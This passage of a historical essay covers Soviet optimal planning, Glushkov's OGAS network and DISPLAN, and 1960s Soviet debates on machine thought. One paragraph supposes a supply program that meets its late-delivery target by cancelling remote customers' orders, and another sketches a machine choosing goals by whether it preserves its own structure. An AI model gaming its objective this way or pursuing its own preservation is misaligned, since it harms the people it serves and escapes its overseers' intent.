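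Katsenelinboigen (1986), in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, calls such models "Marxoidian" and thinks they assume too much. They require a common unit for every kind of labour, simple or highly skilled, and they take the list of final goods as given, even though choosing those goods is a large part of planning.

Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician influential in the Academy of Sciences, was more concerned with practice. Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, lists the proposals he made from 1957 to strengthen planning. Enterprises would have fewer targets and more stable rules, bid for state orders, and contract with one another for supplies.

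The two sides met in April 1960 at a conference in Moscow with more than six hundred participants. Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's leading expert on probability, told them not to worry if Marxist economics came to resemble the Western theory of marginal utility, because all problems of this type share the same mathematics. Kantorovich was ruder, saying that when people removed the padding from some economists' work to put it into a form that a computer could process, they found "either nothing left, or just one big question mark".

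A year later the American economist Robert Campbell wrote that Soviet economists would have to free themselves from Marx if they followed Kantorovich. Kantorovich's enemies had been saying the same thing, and he turned Campbell's claim to his advantage. At a conference in 1963, Gardner reports, he called the supposed departure from Marxism an invention of the bourgeois press. Fourteen economists still signed a letter opposing a Lenin Prize for him, but he shared the prize with Novozhilov and Nemchinov in 1965.

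The orthodox economists were right about the doctrine, since a price that changes with the state's wishes is not an amount of labour. But they did not show that planners could do without such prices. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (Boldyrev, 2024) quotes the British economist John Hicks, who observed that something like a price system is inherent in any problem of maximizing under constraints. A planner who ignores the shadow prices still gives up two Xs for a Y at plant A without knowing it.

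It is hard to say how sincere Kantorovich's Marxism was. Katsenelinboigen, who knew him, could not tell when he was being tactical. Orekhovsky (2021) suggests that the two camps shared a belief that scholars could discover objectively correct prices, and that this belief helped keep prices under state control until 1991.

### Maximize what?

Every price in the two-plant example depends on the rule that only pairs count. Such a rule is called an objective function, the formula that defines what a plan should maximize or minimize. Kantorovich took his from the plywood factories' plan. When he extended the method to the country, somebody had to choose an objective for the whole economy, and this caused a more serious dispute than the one over Marx. If the objective function gives more weight to machine-building than to warm houses, the optimal plan takes coal from households, however good the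 algorithm is.

Ericson distinguishes three answers among the mathematical economists. Kantorovich and others let politics determine the targets, as in 1939, and used the model to find the plan that would meet them at the lowest cost or exceed them by as much as possible. Nemchinov wanted to base the objective function on "rational, scientifically based norms", such as how much housing or meat a person needs. V. A. Volkonskii wanted to base it on users' demand, with market-like feedback. The party leadership would define a good plan under the first scheme, experts under the second, and customers under the third.

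Each of these has a problem. Buyers express their wishes in roubles, and since the state set wages, it would have decided how much each buyer's wishes counted. A nutritionist can say how much protein a worker needs but not how many tanks the country should give up to supply it. Political targets, though seemingly the most straightforward, do not include the exchange rates that a model requires. Leaders would have had to state in advance how many tons of household coal they would sacrifice for another ton of steel. Under the old system, they could call steel a priority and leave the trade-offs to a planner in the autumn.

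Katsenelinboigen goes further, writing that mathematics and computers can help if the main difficulty is a lack of coordination in carrying out the leaders' good intentions. He thinks economic success depends much more on being able to limit those intentions, which might not be good, and on people's freedom to come up with new ideas. An optimal plan places no limit on the leaders' intentions. Wiener's war-game machine had the same flaw, but there the people who wrote the rules had made a mistake. A Soviet plan could also do harm without such a mistake, because it expressed exactly what its authors wanted.

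Even forecasting could get economists into trouble over who was entitled to set goals. In the late 1960s B. N. Mikhalevskii and A. I. Anchishkin began to project the economy's future from its past trends. Conservative planners saw this as a threat to planning by command, because a plan was supposed to express the leaders' will and a forecast left it out. The results were also unwelcome because, according to Katsenelinboigen, they showed that Soviet production per head would still not exceed that of the United States by the 1990s.

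### Do shadow prices centralize or decentralize?

The two-plant example is less decentralized than it looks. B does the right thing without an order, but the centre has chosen the goal and calculated the prices, and it still has to tell A how to divide its day. Novozhilov called this "indirect centralization". The state keeps control of the economy by setting prices, and enterprises choose how to produce.

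From the mid-1960s Katsenelinboigen, Volkonskii and others extended the idea to the whole hierarchy. Each level would calculate prices for the level below it, and the lower level would maximize its profit at those prices. With the right prices, an enterprise pursuing its own profit would also serve the national objective. Katsenelinboigen insists that this was not a market. In his view, every developed economy has prices and profits, and economies differ in whether a centre or a market forms them. He adds that some Western scholars missed this distinction and so mistook supporters of optimal planning for supporters of the market.

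The models assumed that enterprises would report accurate figures to their superiors and try to exceed their plans. In the 1970s critics pointed out that a model ought to explain why enterprises would do so. A group under A. Ya. Lerner at the Institute of Control Problems tried to design incentives for honest reporting. After Lerner said he wanted to emigrate to Israel, the institute dismissed him, and the work made little further progress.

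Economists who wanted real markets also attacked optimal planning. They thought efficiency required decentralized ownership and the party's withdrawal from the economy, and dismissed optimal planning as an attempt to build "a golden cage". Katsenelinboigen partly agrees. He suspects mathematics appealed to many leaders because it promised a better economy without the threat a market would have posed to their power. But he also argues that a modern market needs people who understand these methods, and that training them was worthwhile.

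### Fedorenko's institute

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow was the main home of these ideas. The Academy of Sciences founded it in 1963 around a laboratory that Nemchinov had started five years earlier, but it did not get its first computer until 1967. Its director, Nikolai Fedorenko, was at first an ally of Glushkov and later a rival. The new field also attracted talented mathematicians who could not get the posts they deserved elsewhere because they were Jewish.

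The institute's programme was the "system of optimal functioning of the socialist economy". Fedorenko (1973), in *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning of the Socialist Economy*, called for optimal decisions at every level, from the enterprise to Gosplan. The system covered both calculating plans and carrying them out. Planners would draw up plans through repeated rounds of exchange with the levels below them, whereas Gosplan's ordinary procedure allowed one and a half rounds. They would use shadow prices, and a countrywide computer system would process the data. Enterprises would bid for state orders, as Nemchinov had proposed, and receive credit instead of grants. They could negotiate the price of anything they produced beyond those orders.

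Kantorovich, whose mathematics lay behind much of this work, thought the institute expected too much. Opponents called the hope of computing the whole optimal plan in Moscow "computomania". The data were also poor. Ericson writes that the official balances for many critical goods covered only about 60 percent of production, because so many ministries produced those goods. Planners set many of the more than 400 million basic norms for the use of materials too optimistically, partly to pressure enterprises, and real needs kept changing in ways that nobody in Moscow could know. Even an exact solution to a model built on such norms could therefore be wrong for the actual economy.

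Gosplan, for its part, objected that the institute's optimal plans were forecasts at best, because they lacked the force of a command. It built a model of 18 sectors for the long-term plan to 1990 and expanded it into a table of 260 products by 260, but never used the results in an actual plan. Administrators also rejected the looser controls that went with the system, such as prices and credit, because they saw these as a threat to their own control of the economy. They had some practical grounds for this as well. Ericson notes that experiments with the new rules worked under artificially favorable conditions but had massive unintended consequences, some of which disrupted the planned economy around them.

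Narrower projects did better, though not always clearly. The institute's ideas helped in choosing sites for the cement industry in Central Asia. Gossnab commissioned a management system for the steel industry. Admirers count it among Kantorovich's successes, but *In the service of plenty* finds it unclear whether the programming model worked satisfactorily or improved productivity much.

Gosplan's interest in optimal planning, never strong, faded. In the early 1970s it merged its department for mathematical methods into another department. The section on the subject in its journal, *Planovoe khoziaistvo*, carried ten articles in 1972, two in 1979 and none after that. In the early 1980s Kantorovich complained to the president of the Academy of Sciences that the number of industries making and using such calculations had halved from one five-year plan to the next.

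## Glushkov's design for OGAS and the decisions it left to people

Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, asked how figures would get from a factory to the planners' computers and how a changed order would get back, while Kantorovich and Fedorenko asked how to calculate a good plan. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start work on a computerized system for managing the economy. Glushkov chaired the commission that prepared it. Fedorenko was a member, and so was Starovsky of the Central Statistical Administration, who had twice turned Kantorovich down.

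Much of what historians know about this work comes from Glushkov himself. In January 1982, terminally ill in hospital, he dictated his memories to his daughter Olga. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, prints the long passage on OGAS, and a separate transcription appears as *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*. The two texts sometimes disagree. In Malinovsky's version Glushkov credits the network to "N. Fedorenko and I", while in the other he says he developed it. Malinovsky had worked under Glushkov for years and admired him. The details of the machinery are probably accurate, but Glushkov's account of his opponents' motives should be treated with more caution.

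To prepare his design, Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration, visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963, and had permission to sit in a corner of the Gosplan chairman's office and watch him make decisions. Nemchinov and his students had a rival plan for large computing centres in the main cities, where economists would bring their problems, run them and take the results home. Glushkov thought this was already out of date, because his institute's computer in Kiev had processed measurements sent by radio from the Atlantic. He wanted computers to receive data continuously, not only when somebody brought in a problem.

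### The network

OGAS is usually described as having three levels: a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local points. Glushkov recalled two levels. His first draft had nearly a hundred centres in large industrial cities, though he later gave the number as one to two hundred. Below them were about 20,000 smaller centres in large enterprises and ministries, with shared centres for small enterprises.

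Glushkov described the Moscow centre in his 1974 textbook on automated management systems (ASUs), the computer systems that handle accounting, planning or control in one enterprise, ministry or agency. According to the summary in *Кибернетика и демократическое управление экономикой* (2017), by Glushkov's daughter Vera Glushkova, Zhabin and colleagues, this head centre was to be near the ministries and other central bodies, with fast lines to their computers.

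Fast lines would also join the regional centres, so that an operator could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok straight onto a tape in Moscow. A user anywhere could call up data held anywhere else, after an automatic identity check. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) quotes the historian Ben Peters, who calls the network both "decentralised" and "hierarchical". It could be both because an official in Kiev could read a file in Vladivostok without the right to change a target set in Moscow.

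Under a rule in the textbook, if the government created a new ministry or moved a factory from one ministry to another, the factory's affiliation would change but the network would not. The ministries' own computing centres would also have to follow OGAS's methods. Ministries had reason to dislike this, because they could no longer treat the figures on their factories as their own property.

### A late delivery of steel

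Suppose a tractor plant expects 500 tons of sheet steel on the first of the month and receives 300. Its stock will last six days. The table traces this shortage through the system. It is based on the 1964 plans, with gaps filled from the 1974 textbook and an official draft design of 1980.

| Step | Computer's part | Person's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery arrives | Stores the receipt | A storekeeper enters the weight | 1974 textbook |
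| Check against the plan | Finds the missing 200 tons | None needed | 1980 draft |
| Report to the network | Routes the data | Dispatchers deal with requests for information | 1974 textbook |
| Recalculation | Works out possible remedies | Unknown | 1980 draft |
| Choice of a remedy | Unknown for 1964 | An official in 1980, unknown for 1964 | 1980 draft |
| New order to a steel mill | Presumably sends it | Unknown whether the mill's director could refuse | None |

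For the first step, Glushkov wanted the storekeeper to produce the paper receipt and the computer record in one action, and to enter only what had changed. This would save work and prevent copying errors, but a storekeeper could still follow the director's instructions to enter 250 tons when 300 had arrived. The textbook requires the information from below to be complete, objective and timely, as Gosplan had always required.

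The dispatchers at the third step had the job of getting information to whoever asked for it, and they had no authority over steel. Glushkov called their service "man–machine", although this was the Soviet term for an arrangement in which a computer makes some decisions and people make or approve the rest.

The fifth step matters most. The missing 200 tons could come from another mill or from a customer with lower priority, or the tractor plant could go short and pass the shortage on to farms. An official of Gossnab, the supply agency, might have chosen among these on a screen or a printout, or the program might have chosen and left the official to see only the cases in which somebody complained. Glushkov had written mathematical models for managing the economy that might have settled the question. The plans for the network survived, but according to his recollections, the commission removed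 the whole economic part of the project, the authorities burned it as top secret, and his institute could not reconstruct it.

The 1980 draft is clearer that officials make the decisions, since it describes state bodies solving management problems with the help of OGAS. But it is weak evidence of what Glushkov had wanted sixteen years earlier. Although he was the scientific head of the 1980 project, he did not sign the draft. Glushkova and Zhabin explain that it provided computer services to existing government bodies, whereas he had wanted to reorganize how the country was run.

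Even a rule that an official must approve every change would have given people only limited control. If each of the 20,000 local points reported one missed delivery a day, a hundred officials would have had 200 cases each, or less than two and a half minutes per case. One a day is a modest guess, because Soviet suppliers and customers broke up to half of their contracts. Somebody would have had to decide which cases officials saw, and that decision would probably have been written into the program.

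### Ten billion clerks

Glushkov argued that the country had no alternative to computers, and he cited a figure in support. Pikhorovich (2022), in *Glushkov and His Ideas*, takes the figure from a book of interviews that Vitaly Moev conducted with Glushkov in the 1970s. Glushkov held that humanity faced two "information barriers", points at which existing ways of managing an economy no longer worked. People overcame the first, when clan economies broke up, by inventing money and trade as well as the chain of command. He thought a second barrier, which these inventions could not overcome, had been approaching since the 1930s.

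By his estimate, managing the Soviet economy in the mid-1970s took about 10^16 mathematical operations a year. A person without a machine can do about a million a year, which is roughly eight a minute for 2,000 working hours. So:

10^16 operations ÷ 10^6 operations per person = 10^10 people

That is ten billion, more than twice the population of the world at the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear what Glushkov was counting. He gave a figure of 10^14 operations for the 1930s, which at the same rate per person would have required 100 million people doing sums. The Soviet Union had far fewer clerks then, and it still built steelworks and dams. The figure must therefore be the number of operations needed to run the economy well by some standard, and it depends heavily on the standard and the method used.

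Balancing all 12 million Soviet goods by ordinary elimination would take about 6 × 10^20 multiplications, sixty thousand times Glushkov's figure. If each good uses a hundred others directly, a computer could instead repeat the kind of correction that closed the steel and coal balances, and fifty rounds would take 6 × 10^10 multiplications, well under a hundred-thousandth of his figure. More calculation doesn't help if the model is wrong, however. Danilov-Danilyan (2022), in *Цифровизация 2020-х и кибернетизация 1960-х*, argues that the models economists built in the 1960s for the optimal planning system were unsuited to its goals.

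Even if 10^16 is about right, it is a much weaker argument for managing the economy from one centre than for using computers. Clerks plainly could not do that much work. But spread over a year, 10^16 operations come to about 320 million a second, or 16,000 a second for each of the 20,000 local points. Much of this would be work such as scheduling lathes, which a factory can do on its own computer without sending the details to Moscow. American offices had adopted electronic computers without a national plan, and Glushkov complained that Soviet planners were meanwhile still using 1939-era calculating machines.

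The best reason to connect the computers is that factories depend on one another. The tractor plant cannot plan next week without knowing what the mill will ship. Glushkov believed that computers could do this job effectively only as a single complex, with no competition and no trade secrets. He was partly right, because a firm that conceals its stocks distorts everyone else's calculations. But Soviet directors also concealed their stocks, even though they did not compete for customers. The need to exchange information also does not determine who should decide, since the plant and the mill could use a network to renegotiate their contract directly.

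Glushkov accepted this reasoning in his own laboratories. Discussing automated experiments, he said that every sensor could in principle send its readings to one large machine, but that the data flows would become huge and the software complicated. He recommended putting a small computer inside each instrument and a larger one nearby, and using the big machine when these needed it. An economy differs from a laboratory because its parts compete for the same materials, such as steel, but he had at least seen that a lot of calculation can be spread across many places.

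### Electronic payments

The first version of the project included electronic money. Glushkov did not explain in his recollections how it would have worked. In general, such a system keeps each person's balance on a computer and transfers money from the buyer's balance to the shop's with each purchase. This would have given planners a record of what households bought. With cash, the state knew what it paid in wages and what its own shops took in, but not what happened to the money in between. Electronic money would also have made bribes and black-market sales harder to hide. Malinovsky lists measures against graft among Glushkov's other proposals.

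Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but advised Glushkov to take out electronic payments. He thought they would only stir up controversy and that the planning models would work without them. Glushkov, who recalled no technical objection to the payments, dropped them for tactical reasons before the commission reviewed the project. He wrote to the party's Central Committee about them separately. The letter was discussed several times, but nothing came of it.

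The idea returned in the 1980 draft, which included a complete change to cashless payment for goods and services, along with computer records of medical care, household bills and employment. With electronic payment, buyers still decide what to buy, but whoever runs the accounts gains new power. That official could see every purchase and could in principle stop a particular person from making one.

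### DISPLAN

Glushkov's later proposal for DISPLAN, a system of planning by dialogue, gives the clearest picture of how he thought planners and computers should work together. In the system, which he put forward in 1973, a planner proposes a change and the computer calculates its effect on all the balances. Glushkova and her co-author Karpets, who describe DISPLAN in the same book as the history of OGAS, write that he meant it to become the core of a new way of planning.

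The dialogue starts from a plan that does not balance. The computer lists the shortages, and the planners work on the largest until another one exceeds it, then turn to that one. Each remedy must be a specific measure, such as saving material, opening a factory sooner or changing what the country imports, and somebody must be responsible for it.

The steel and coal economy illustrates the procedure. The machine-builders are again to get 9 more tons of steel, which requires 110 tons of steel and 210 tons of coal in total. Suppose the mills can make only 104 tons of steel and the mines can produce only 207 tons of coal.

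| Measure | Steel needed | Steel capacity | Coal needed from the mines | Coal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 110 | 104 | 210 | 207 |
| Open a furnace early | 110 | 108 | 210 | 207 |
| Import 3 tons of coal | 109.7 | 108 | 206.7 | 207 |
| Give the machine-builders 1.5 tons less | 108 | 108 | 205 | 207 |

Steel is the larger shortage at first, so the planners look for a furnace. Using it leaves steel 2 tons short and coal 3 tons short, so they import coal. This also slightly reduces the need for steel, because the mines use less of it. The computer does the arithmetic, while the planners come up with the furnace and the imports.

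The last row, unlike the others, involves a choice. The planners could have closed the final gap in steel by cutting the households' coal instead of the machine-builders' steel, but they would have had to cut 15 tons, because a ton of coal uses only a tenth of a ton of steel. DISPLAN could show a planner both options in moments. Under the old procedure, he might have cut the households' coal without ever learning how much coal it took to save the steel. Somebody with authority would still have to decide whether 1.5 tons of steel for machines are worth 15 tons of coal for stoves.

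DISPLAN was a more modest and practical use of computers than calculating an optimal plan, because planners didn't first have to write down an objective function for the whole country. They did have to trust the norms for the use of materials, and the people who introduced DISPLAN found that making those norms reliable took a great deal of work. One working version handled only up to 1,200 items and 100 resources, while Gosplan and the ministries kept balances for tens of thousands of goods.

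DISPLAN was also supposed to make planning continuous. When new data came in, the computer would immediately recalculate the forecasts, and the plans would change with them. Glushkova and Karpets do not explain who would approve these changes. They report that by 1990 computers did about 90 percent of planning calculations in Ukraine, where the republic's management system used DISPLAN. This figure covers only calculations, so it does not show how many decisions officials still made themselves.

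### Twenty billion roubles

When Kosygin asked what OGAS would cost, Glushkov told him 20 billion roubles, most of it over three five-year plans. He expected the first 5 billion to bring in more than 5 billion within five years, and the total return after fifteen years to be at least 100 billion, which he called a conservative figure. He also told Kosygin that OGAS was more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined, and would succeed only if the state organized and funded it as it had those two.

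The costs were at least partly for things that engineers could count, such as computers and cables. Glushkov's projected return of five roubles for every rouble spent was much more speculative, because in 1964 nobody had tried his methods across a whole enterprise. His institute had measured gains from computers in particular processes, including a 4 percent increase in soda output at one works, but those came from running equipment better. His team's first factory management system, at a television plant in Lvov, did not start work until 1967.

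Later estimates of the return were much lower. The 1980 draft put the cost of OGAS at 75 billion roubles up to 1990 and the benefit by that year at 75 to 105 billion, or 1 to 1.4 roubles for each rouble spent. Automating every part of the economy would have cost 150 billion or more. The 1964 and 1980 estimates cover different systems, so the difference does not prove that Glushkov was wrong in 1964. But the 1980 estimate has problems too. The designers promised that OGAS would pay for itself in 1.2 years, which would require a gain of over 60 billion a year on a cost of 75 billion. Glushkova and Zhabin calculate that 75 billion was 5.8 percent of state spending over the previous five years, so the promised annual gain was about a quarter of the yearly state budget.

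### The hammer and the signature

Glushkov did not think any of this would put machines in charge. He thought a computer strengthens the brain as a hammer strengthens the hand and a microscope the eye, so it does not compete with the person who uses it. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had made much the same argument in 1955, using an excavator as their example.

In one of his early projects, Glushkov's team used a computer in Kiev to advise the operators of a Bessemer converter at a works in Dneprodzerzhinsk. The converter made steel by blowing air through molten iron to burn off the carbon. A blow took about 12 minutes, and steel with too little carbon was fit only for cheap uses. The operators therefore stopped early, waited 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory test, and often had to blow again. The team connected the converter's sensors to the computer by telegraph. The operator still controlled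 the process, and output rose by at least 10 percent.

Glushkov kept the operators for a practical reason. If the steel froze in the converter, the works would have to blow up the vessel and lose tens of millions of roubles. No director would risk that on a machine he did not understand, and it was unclear who would be responsible. Glushkov said that his team had thought "in the beginning" of an assistant, not a replacement, which suggests that he expected the operator's role to shrink as directors came to trust the machine.

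Glushkov went further in his own institute, where his deputies had spent six months failing to agree on how to divide up the office space. He gave them a procedure. A technician would keep files on rooms and staff, the chief engineer would set a standard for the space each piece of equipment needed, and each department would get more or less space than average, depending on its priority. The rooms would then be allotted "almost automatically", and a deputy would only have to sign. People would still make decisions when they set the standards and priorities, but the deputy would be approving a result rather than using a tool to reach his own decision.

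Glushkov also had a firm rule that if a deputy had spent an hour and a half on a question, he would not reverse the deputy's decision after five minutes with someone who had come to complain. The rule is sensible for a director, but an official who applied it to a supply plan that a computer had worked on all night would almost never change the plan.

The information barrier makes this worse. If ten billion people could not do the calculation by hand, no ministry could check it by hand, and the official would have to take most of it on trust. People trust microscopes in the same way, but they can test a microscope on a specimen they already know. A planning office could run a similar test by picking a few orders at random each week and having people trace them back to the factory floor. Glushkov had used random checks himself to see whether departments were really using their rooms. Every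 week a computer chose room numbers at random, and he sent inspectors to try the doors. In his account of OGAS he mentions no such check on the plan.

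## Can a machine think, and should it decide? The dispute of the 1960s

When Glushkov compared the computer to a hammer, he assumed that a computer has no ideas of its own. In the early 1960s, Soviet mathematicians and philosophers were arguing over whether that would always be true. Their dispute matters for planning because it is easy to infer that a machine that cannot think cannot really decide anything, and that people therefore stay in charge however much work they hand over to it.

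### Kolmogorov's lecture

In 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, the probability theorist who had spoken up for Kantorovich's prices a year earlier, lectured at Moscow State University on "Automata and Life". Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968), in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, reprinted an account of the lecture that one of his colleagues had written for a general audience. His argument comes down to three premises:

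1. Whether something thinks depends on what it does, whatever its material.
2. A system of very many parts, each doing nothing but arithmetic, can gain properties that no single part has.
3. No known law prevents such a system from doing what a thinking being does.

If all three hold, people could in principle build a thinking being.

The first premise meant revising the definition of life given by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, as the way in which protein bodies exist. Kolmogorov said this had been a good definition for its time, but that space travellers might soon meet living things with a different chemistry, perhaps a thinking mould spread over rocks. He proposed judging by behaviour, so that a system thinks if a person can hold an intelligent discussion of modern science with it. The British mathematician Alan Turing had suggested a similar test, based on whether anyone could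 tell a machine from a human being. Kolmogorov thought this missed the main point, because a new kind of thinking being might not resemble people at all.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is easy to accept in simple cases. For example, a few switches in a computer can add numbers together, though no single switch can. It is much less obvious that thinking arises in the same way. Kolmogorov did not claim to have shown that it does, and mainly tried to rebut reasons for ruling it out.

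One argument that machines cannot think came from mathematical logic. Every sufficiently rich formal system contains questions that cannot be answered within it, and some people concluded that machines could only follow the system's rules while humans found the answers. Kolmogorov replied that this compares a real machine with an imaginary human who can answer everything, and that by the same standard real people don't think either.

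He had a weaker answer to those who said that the brain has too many cells to copy. He argued that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information, so a model of it might need far fewer parts than a model of the whole brain. In his example, a slalom skier processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard work. But he admitted that cybernetics had made little progress with skills like the skier's. Researchers had studied the simplest reflexes and formal logic, but hardly anything in between.

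Kolmogorov was scathing about the machines of his own day. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) quotes him as writing, "In practice, I am a big sceptic." His example was a composing machine whose memory held about seventy songs. It took four notes from one song, found all the songs containing the same four notes in the same order, picked one at random and copied its next note. Then it repeated the search with the latest four notes. If the machine had to match seven notes, it would almost never find a second song that fitted, and would copy the first one to the end. If it had to match only two, it would have so many choices that the tune would become incoherent. Kolmogorov objected that nobody could yet say how a being that needs music differs from one that doesn't, so the designers were imitating only the outward features of composing.

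Kolmogorov also made fun of a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who wanted to move the teaching of medicine to engineering colleges, arguing that the body's cycles obey the equations of automatic control. Kolmogorov said such people would first have to learn what doctors already knew. A Gosplan official could have raised the same objection to a mathematician who offered to manage the supply of steel.

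### Needs and aims

A year before the lecture, a philosophy journal published an exchange on the narrower question of whether a machine could have aims. M. N. Andryushchenko had argued in an earlier article that a machine "has no aim, no needs, and no criteria" and therefore cannot think. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) answered by sketching a machine that would set its own goals. The exchange was translated into English as *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*.

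People would give this machine a general procedure, a store of human knowledge and artificial sense organs. The machine would use these to work out several possible sets of instructions for its own behaviour, compare them by a general criterion and adopt the best. The three authors suggested that one such criterion could be whether the machine preserved its own structure. The machine would in effect set a goal by choosing a set of instructions and pursue it by following them.

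Andryushchenko's reply began with the purpose of goals. An animal must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it dies if the exchange stops even briefly. Its senses, and eventually its thinking, develop to serve this need. A computer has no such need. It can stand switched off at an industrial exhibition without harm, and isolation is the best way to preserve it. The same is true of a cybernetic toy that learns to steer around an obstacle. Its designer could just as easily have made it ram the obstacle repeatedly, since neither course makes any difference to the toy.

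This is a good argument about where a machine's aims come from, but it is little help in predicting how the machine will behave once it has them. A device that always chooses the course most likely to preserve its structure will avoid damage, whether or not the damage matters to it. Also, people supply the criterion, but the machine works out the instructions. Suppose officials tell a supply program to minimize the number of late deliveries. Because a cancelled order is never late, the program can do this by cancelling the orders of remote customers, even though no official decided to cut them off.

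Ernst Kolman, who had defended cybernetics in 1955, objected to Kolmogorov on similar lines. His reply, which Berg and his co-editors printed after the lecture, was headed "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think". Kolman thought that Kolmogorov had stretched his definitions to make them fit. By that method, he wrote, there is no difference between dogs and chairs, because both have four legs. He argued that people evolved, whereas machines are products of human labour, however freely they seem to act. Even a machine that forms scientific hypotheses, he said, does so only because somebody programmed it to.

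Kolman supported this by quoting Kolmogorov, who had written in an encyclopedia in the 1950s that the most complex machines perform only auxiliary operations for purposes that people set. But by 1961 Kolmogorov had changed his view, and he told his audience that cybernetics also had to explain how aims arise, as well as study systems whose aims are set in advance. Living things act purposefully, though nobody gave them their purposes. If evolution could produce aims without a designer, then the rule that people set a machine's aims describes the machines built so far and may not hold for every possible machine.

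The two men agreed more than Kolman's heading suggests. Kolman allowed that scientists might one day describe feeling and will in formal terms, and that nothing would then prevent a machine from reproducing them. He insisted only that this was a remote hypothesis.

### Fourteen hundred people in a stadium

Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, made the case against thinking machines in "The Game", a short story that a popular science magazine published in 1961. As Kirtchik retells it, 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians gather in a stadium. Each follows simple instructions for receiving a 0 or 1 from some neighbours and passing a 0 or 1 to others. After several hours, the organizer tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

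Two people are enough to show how people could do this without knowing it. Both receive the same two binary digits. The first passes on a 1 if the digits differ and a 0 if they match. The second passes on a 1 if both digits are 1, and otherwise a 0. When two 1s arrive, the second person passes on a 1 and the first a 0. Read in that order, these make 10, which is two in binary. The pair have added one and one without either needing to know that it was a sum. Enough such pairs, suitably connected, can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

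The organizer argues that if people, who can think, had no idea what they were doing, nobody can seriously claim that a device thinks when its parts cannot. He concludes that "even the most subtle imitation of thinking by machines is not thinking itself".

Dneprov's conclusion follows from the participants' ignorance only if we assume that a system cannot understand what none of its parts understands. Kolmogorov denied this. The assumption would also imply that a human translator does not understand Portuguese, since no single nerve cell in the translator's brain does.

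Kirtchik points out that the story closely anticipates the "Chinese room", a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the person understands none of them. The standard reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rules and records might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize all the rules, work without the room and still not understand Chinese. The standard reply is a stronger objection to Dneprov's version, because each mathematician carries out only a tiny part of the program and so would not be expected to understand the sentence.

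The stadium is more disturbing as a picture of control. If the organizer fed in the coal and steel balances instead of a Portuguese sentence, the digits that came out could be an order to cut households' coal by nine tons. The households would be cold whether or not the stadium understood anything about coal. The docker in Agapov's 1950 article could refuse to unload grenades because he knew what was in the crates, but none of the 1,400 people in the stadium could have refused to make the cut, because none of them knew they were making one.

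### Ilyenkov and thinking as a social activity

The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov believed that both sides were looking for thought in the wrong place. He was an unorthodox Marxist who had come to Marx's method through Hegel. According to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, he organized a reading group on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* in his apartment in 1956. In 1966 he, Arsenyev and Davydov published a paper on machines and people, and in 1968 he published a satirical story, "The Mystery of the Black Box". Kirtchik writes that he was arguing against Kolmogorov in particular.

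His main premise was that thinking is something people do together. A child learns to think by taking part in language and work and by using things that earlier generations made. The brain is necessary for this, but it is only the organ of an activity that goes on largely outside it. A model of one brain, however exact, would therefore leave out most of what thinking is.

*The philosophical disability of reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) gives an example of Ilyenkov's favourite kind of evidence. Alexander Suvorov attended a school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk and later graduated from Moscow University. A student once asked him how his mind could have developed if, as materialists believed, everything in the mind comes through the senses. Suvorov received the question through a finger alphabet and answered that he and his fellow pupils did see and hear, "by the eyes of all our friends, all people,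 all humankind".

The case is good evidence that other people can supply much of what a mind needs, but weaker evidence that a machine could never have one. Ilyenkov held, in Chukhrov's account, that creating artificial thought would require creating a whole civilization of machines, independent of the human one. But Suvorov did not need a separate civilization of the deaf-blind, because patient teachers and a suitable alphabet helped him join the existing one. If thinking comes from taking part in a civilization, the question is whether a machine could take part in ours. Ilyenkov can rule that out only with a further premise, such as Andryushchenko's claim that a machine has no needs.

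Ilyenkov's second argument was that a computer has to solve a contradiction or get rid of it, because its logic cannot contain one. In the tradition of Hegel and Marx, contradictions include real conflicts between opposing demands as well as logical mistakes, and thinking advances by working through such conflicts.

The toy economy of steel and coal illustrates what he meant. Suppose the leadership wants 89 tons of steel for the machine-builders and 100 tons of coal for households. This takes 210 tons of coal in all, but the mines can produce only 200. A linear programme with these demands has no solution, and the computer will report that. A planner might instead start from the conflict and ask why the machine-builders need so much steel, look for coal abroad, or tell the leadership that it cannot have both.

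Ilyenkov's claim that machines can never handle contradictions goes too far. A program can store conflicting readings from two thermometers without breaking down, and one like Glushkov's DISPLAN can show what would have to be given up under each way of resolving conflicting demands. But Ilyenkov was right that choosing among these options depends on what the demands were for.

Ilyenkov's most useful argument holds whatever machines can do. In the 1966 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that Western technical intellectuals were confused about the problem of "man–machine" because they had posed it wrongly. It was really "a problem of the relationship between man and man", with machinery in between. When an automatic lathe replaces a turner, the turner loses his job because a manager bought the lathe. The critics of 1950 had made a crude version of this point about capitalists and robots. Ilyenkov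 and his co-authors also aimed theirs at the West, but it applies to the Soviet Union as well. Kitov's proposal to close government departments as computers took over their work would have changed who gave orders to whom.

### The Black Box

In "The Mystery of the Black Box", which Chukhrov summarizes, a cybernetics expert named Adam Adamich decides that the brain is essentially no different from a computer and that machines can improve faster than people. He dismisses reason, will and ideals as leftover mythology. His machines learn by themselves, improve themselves and multiply into a single network of specialists.

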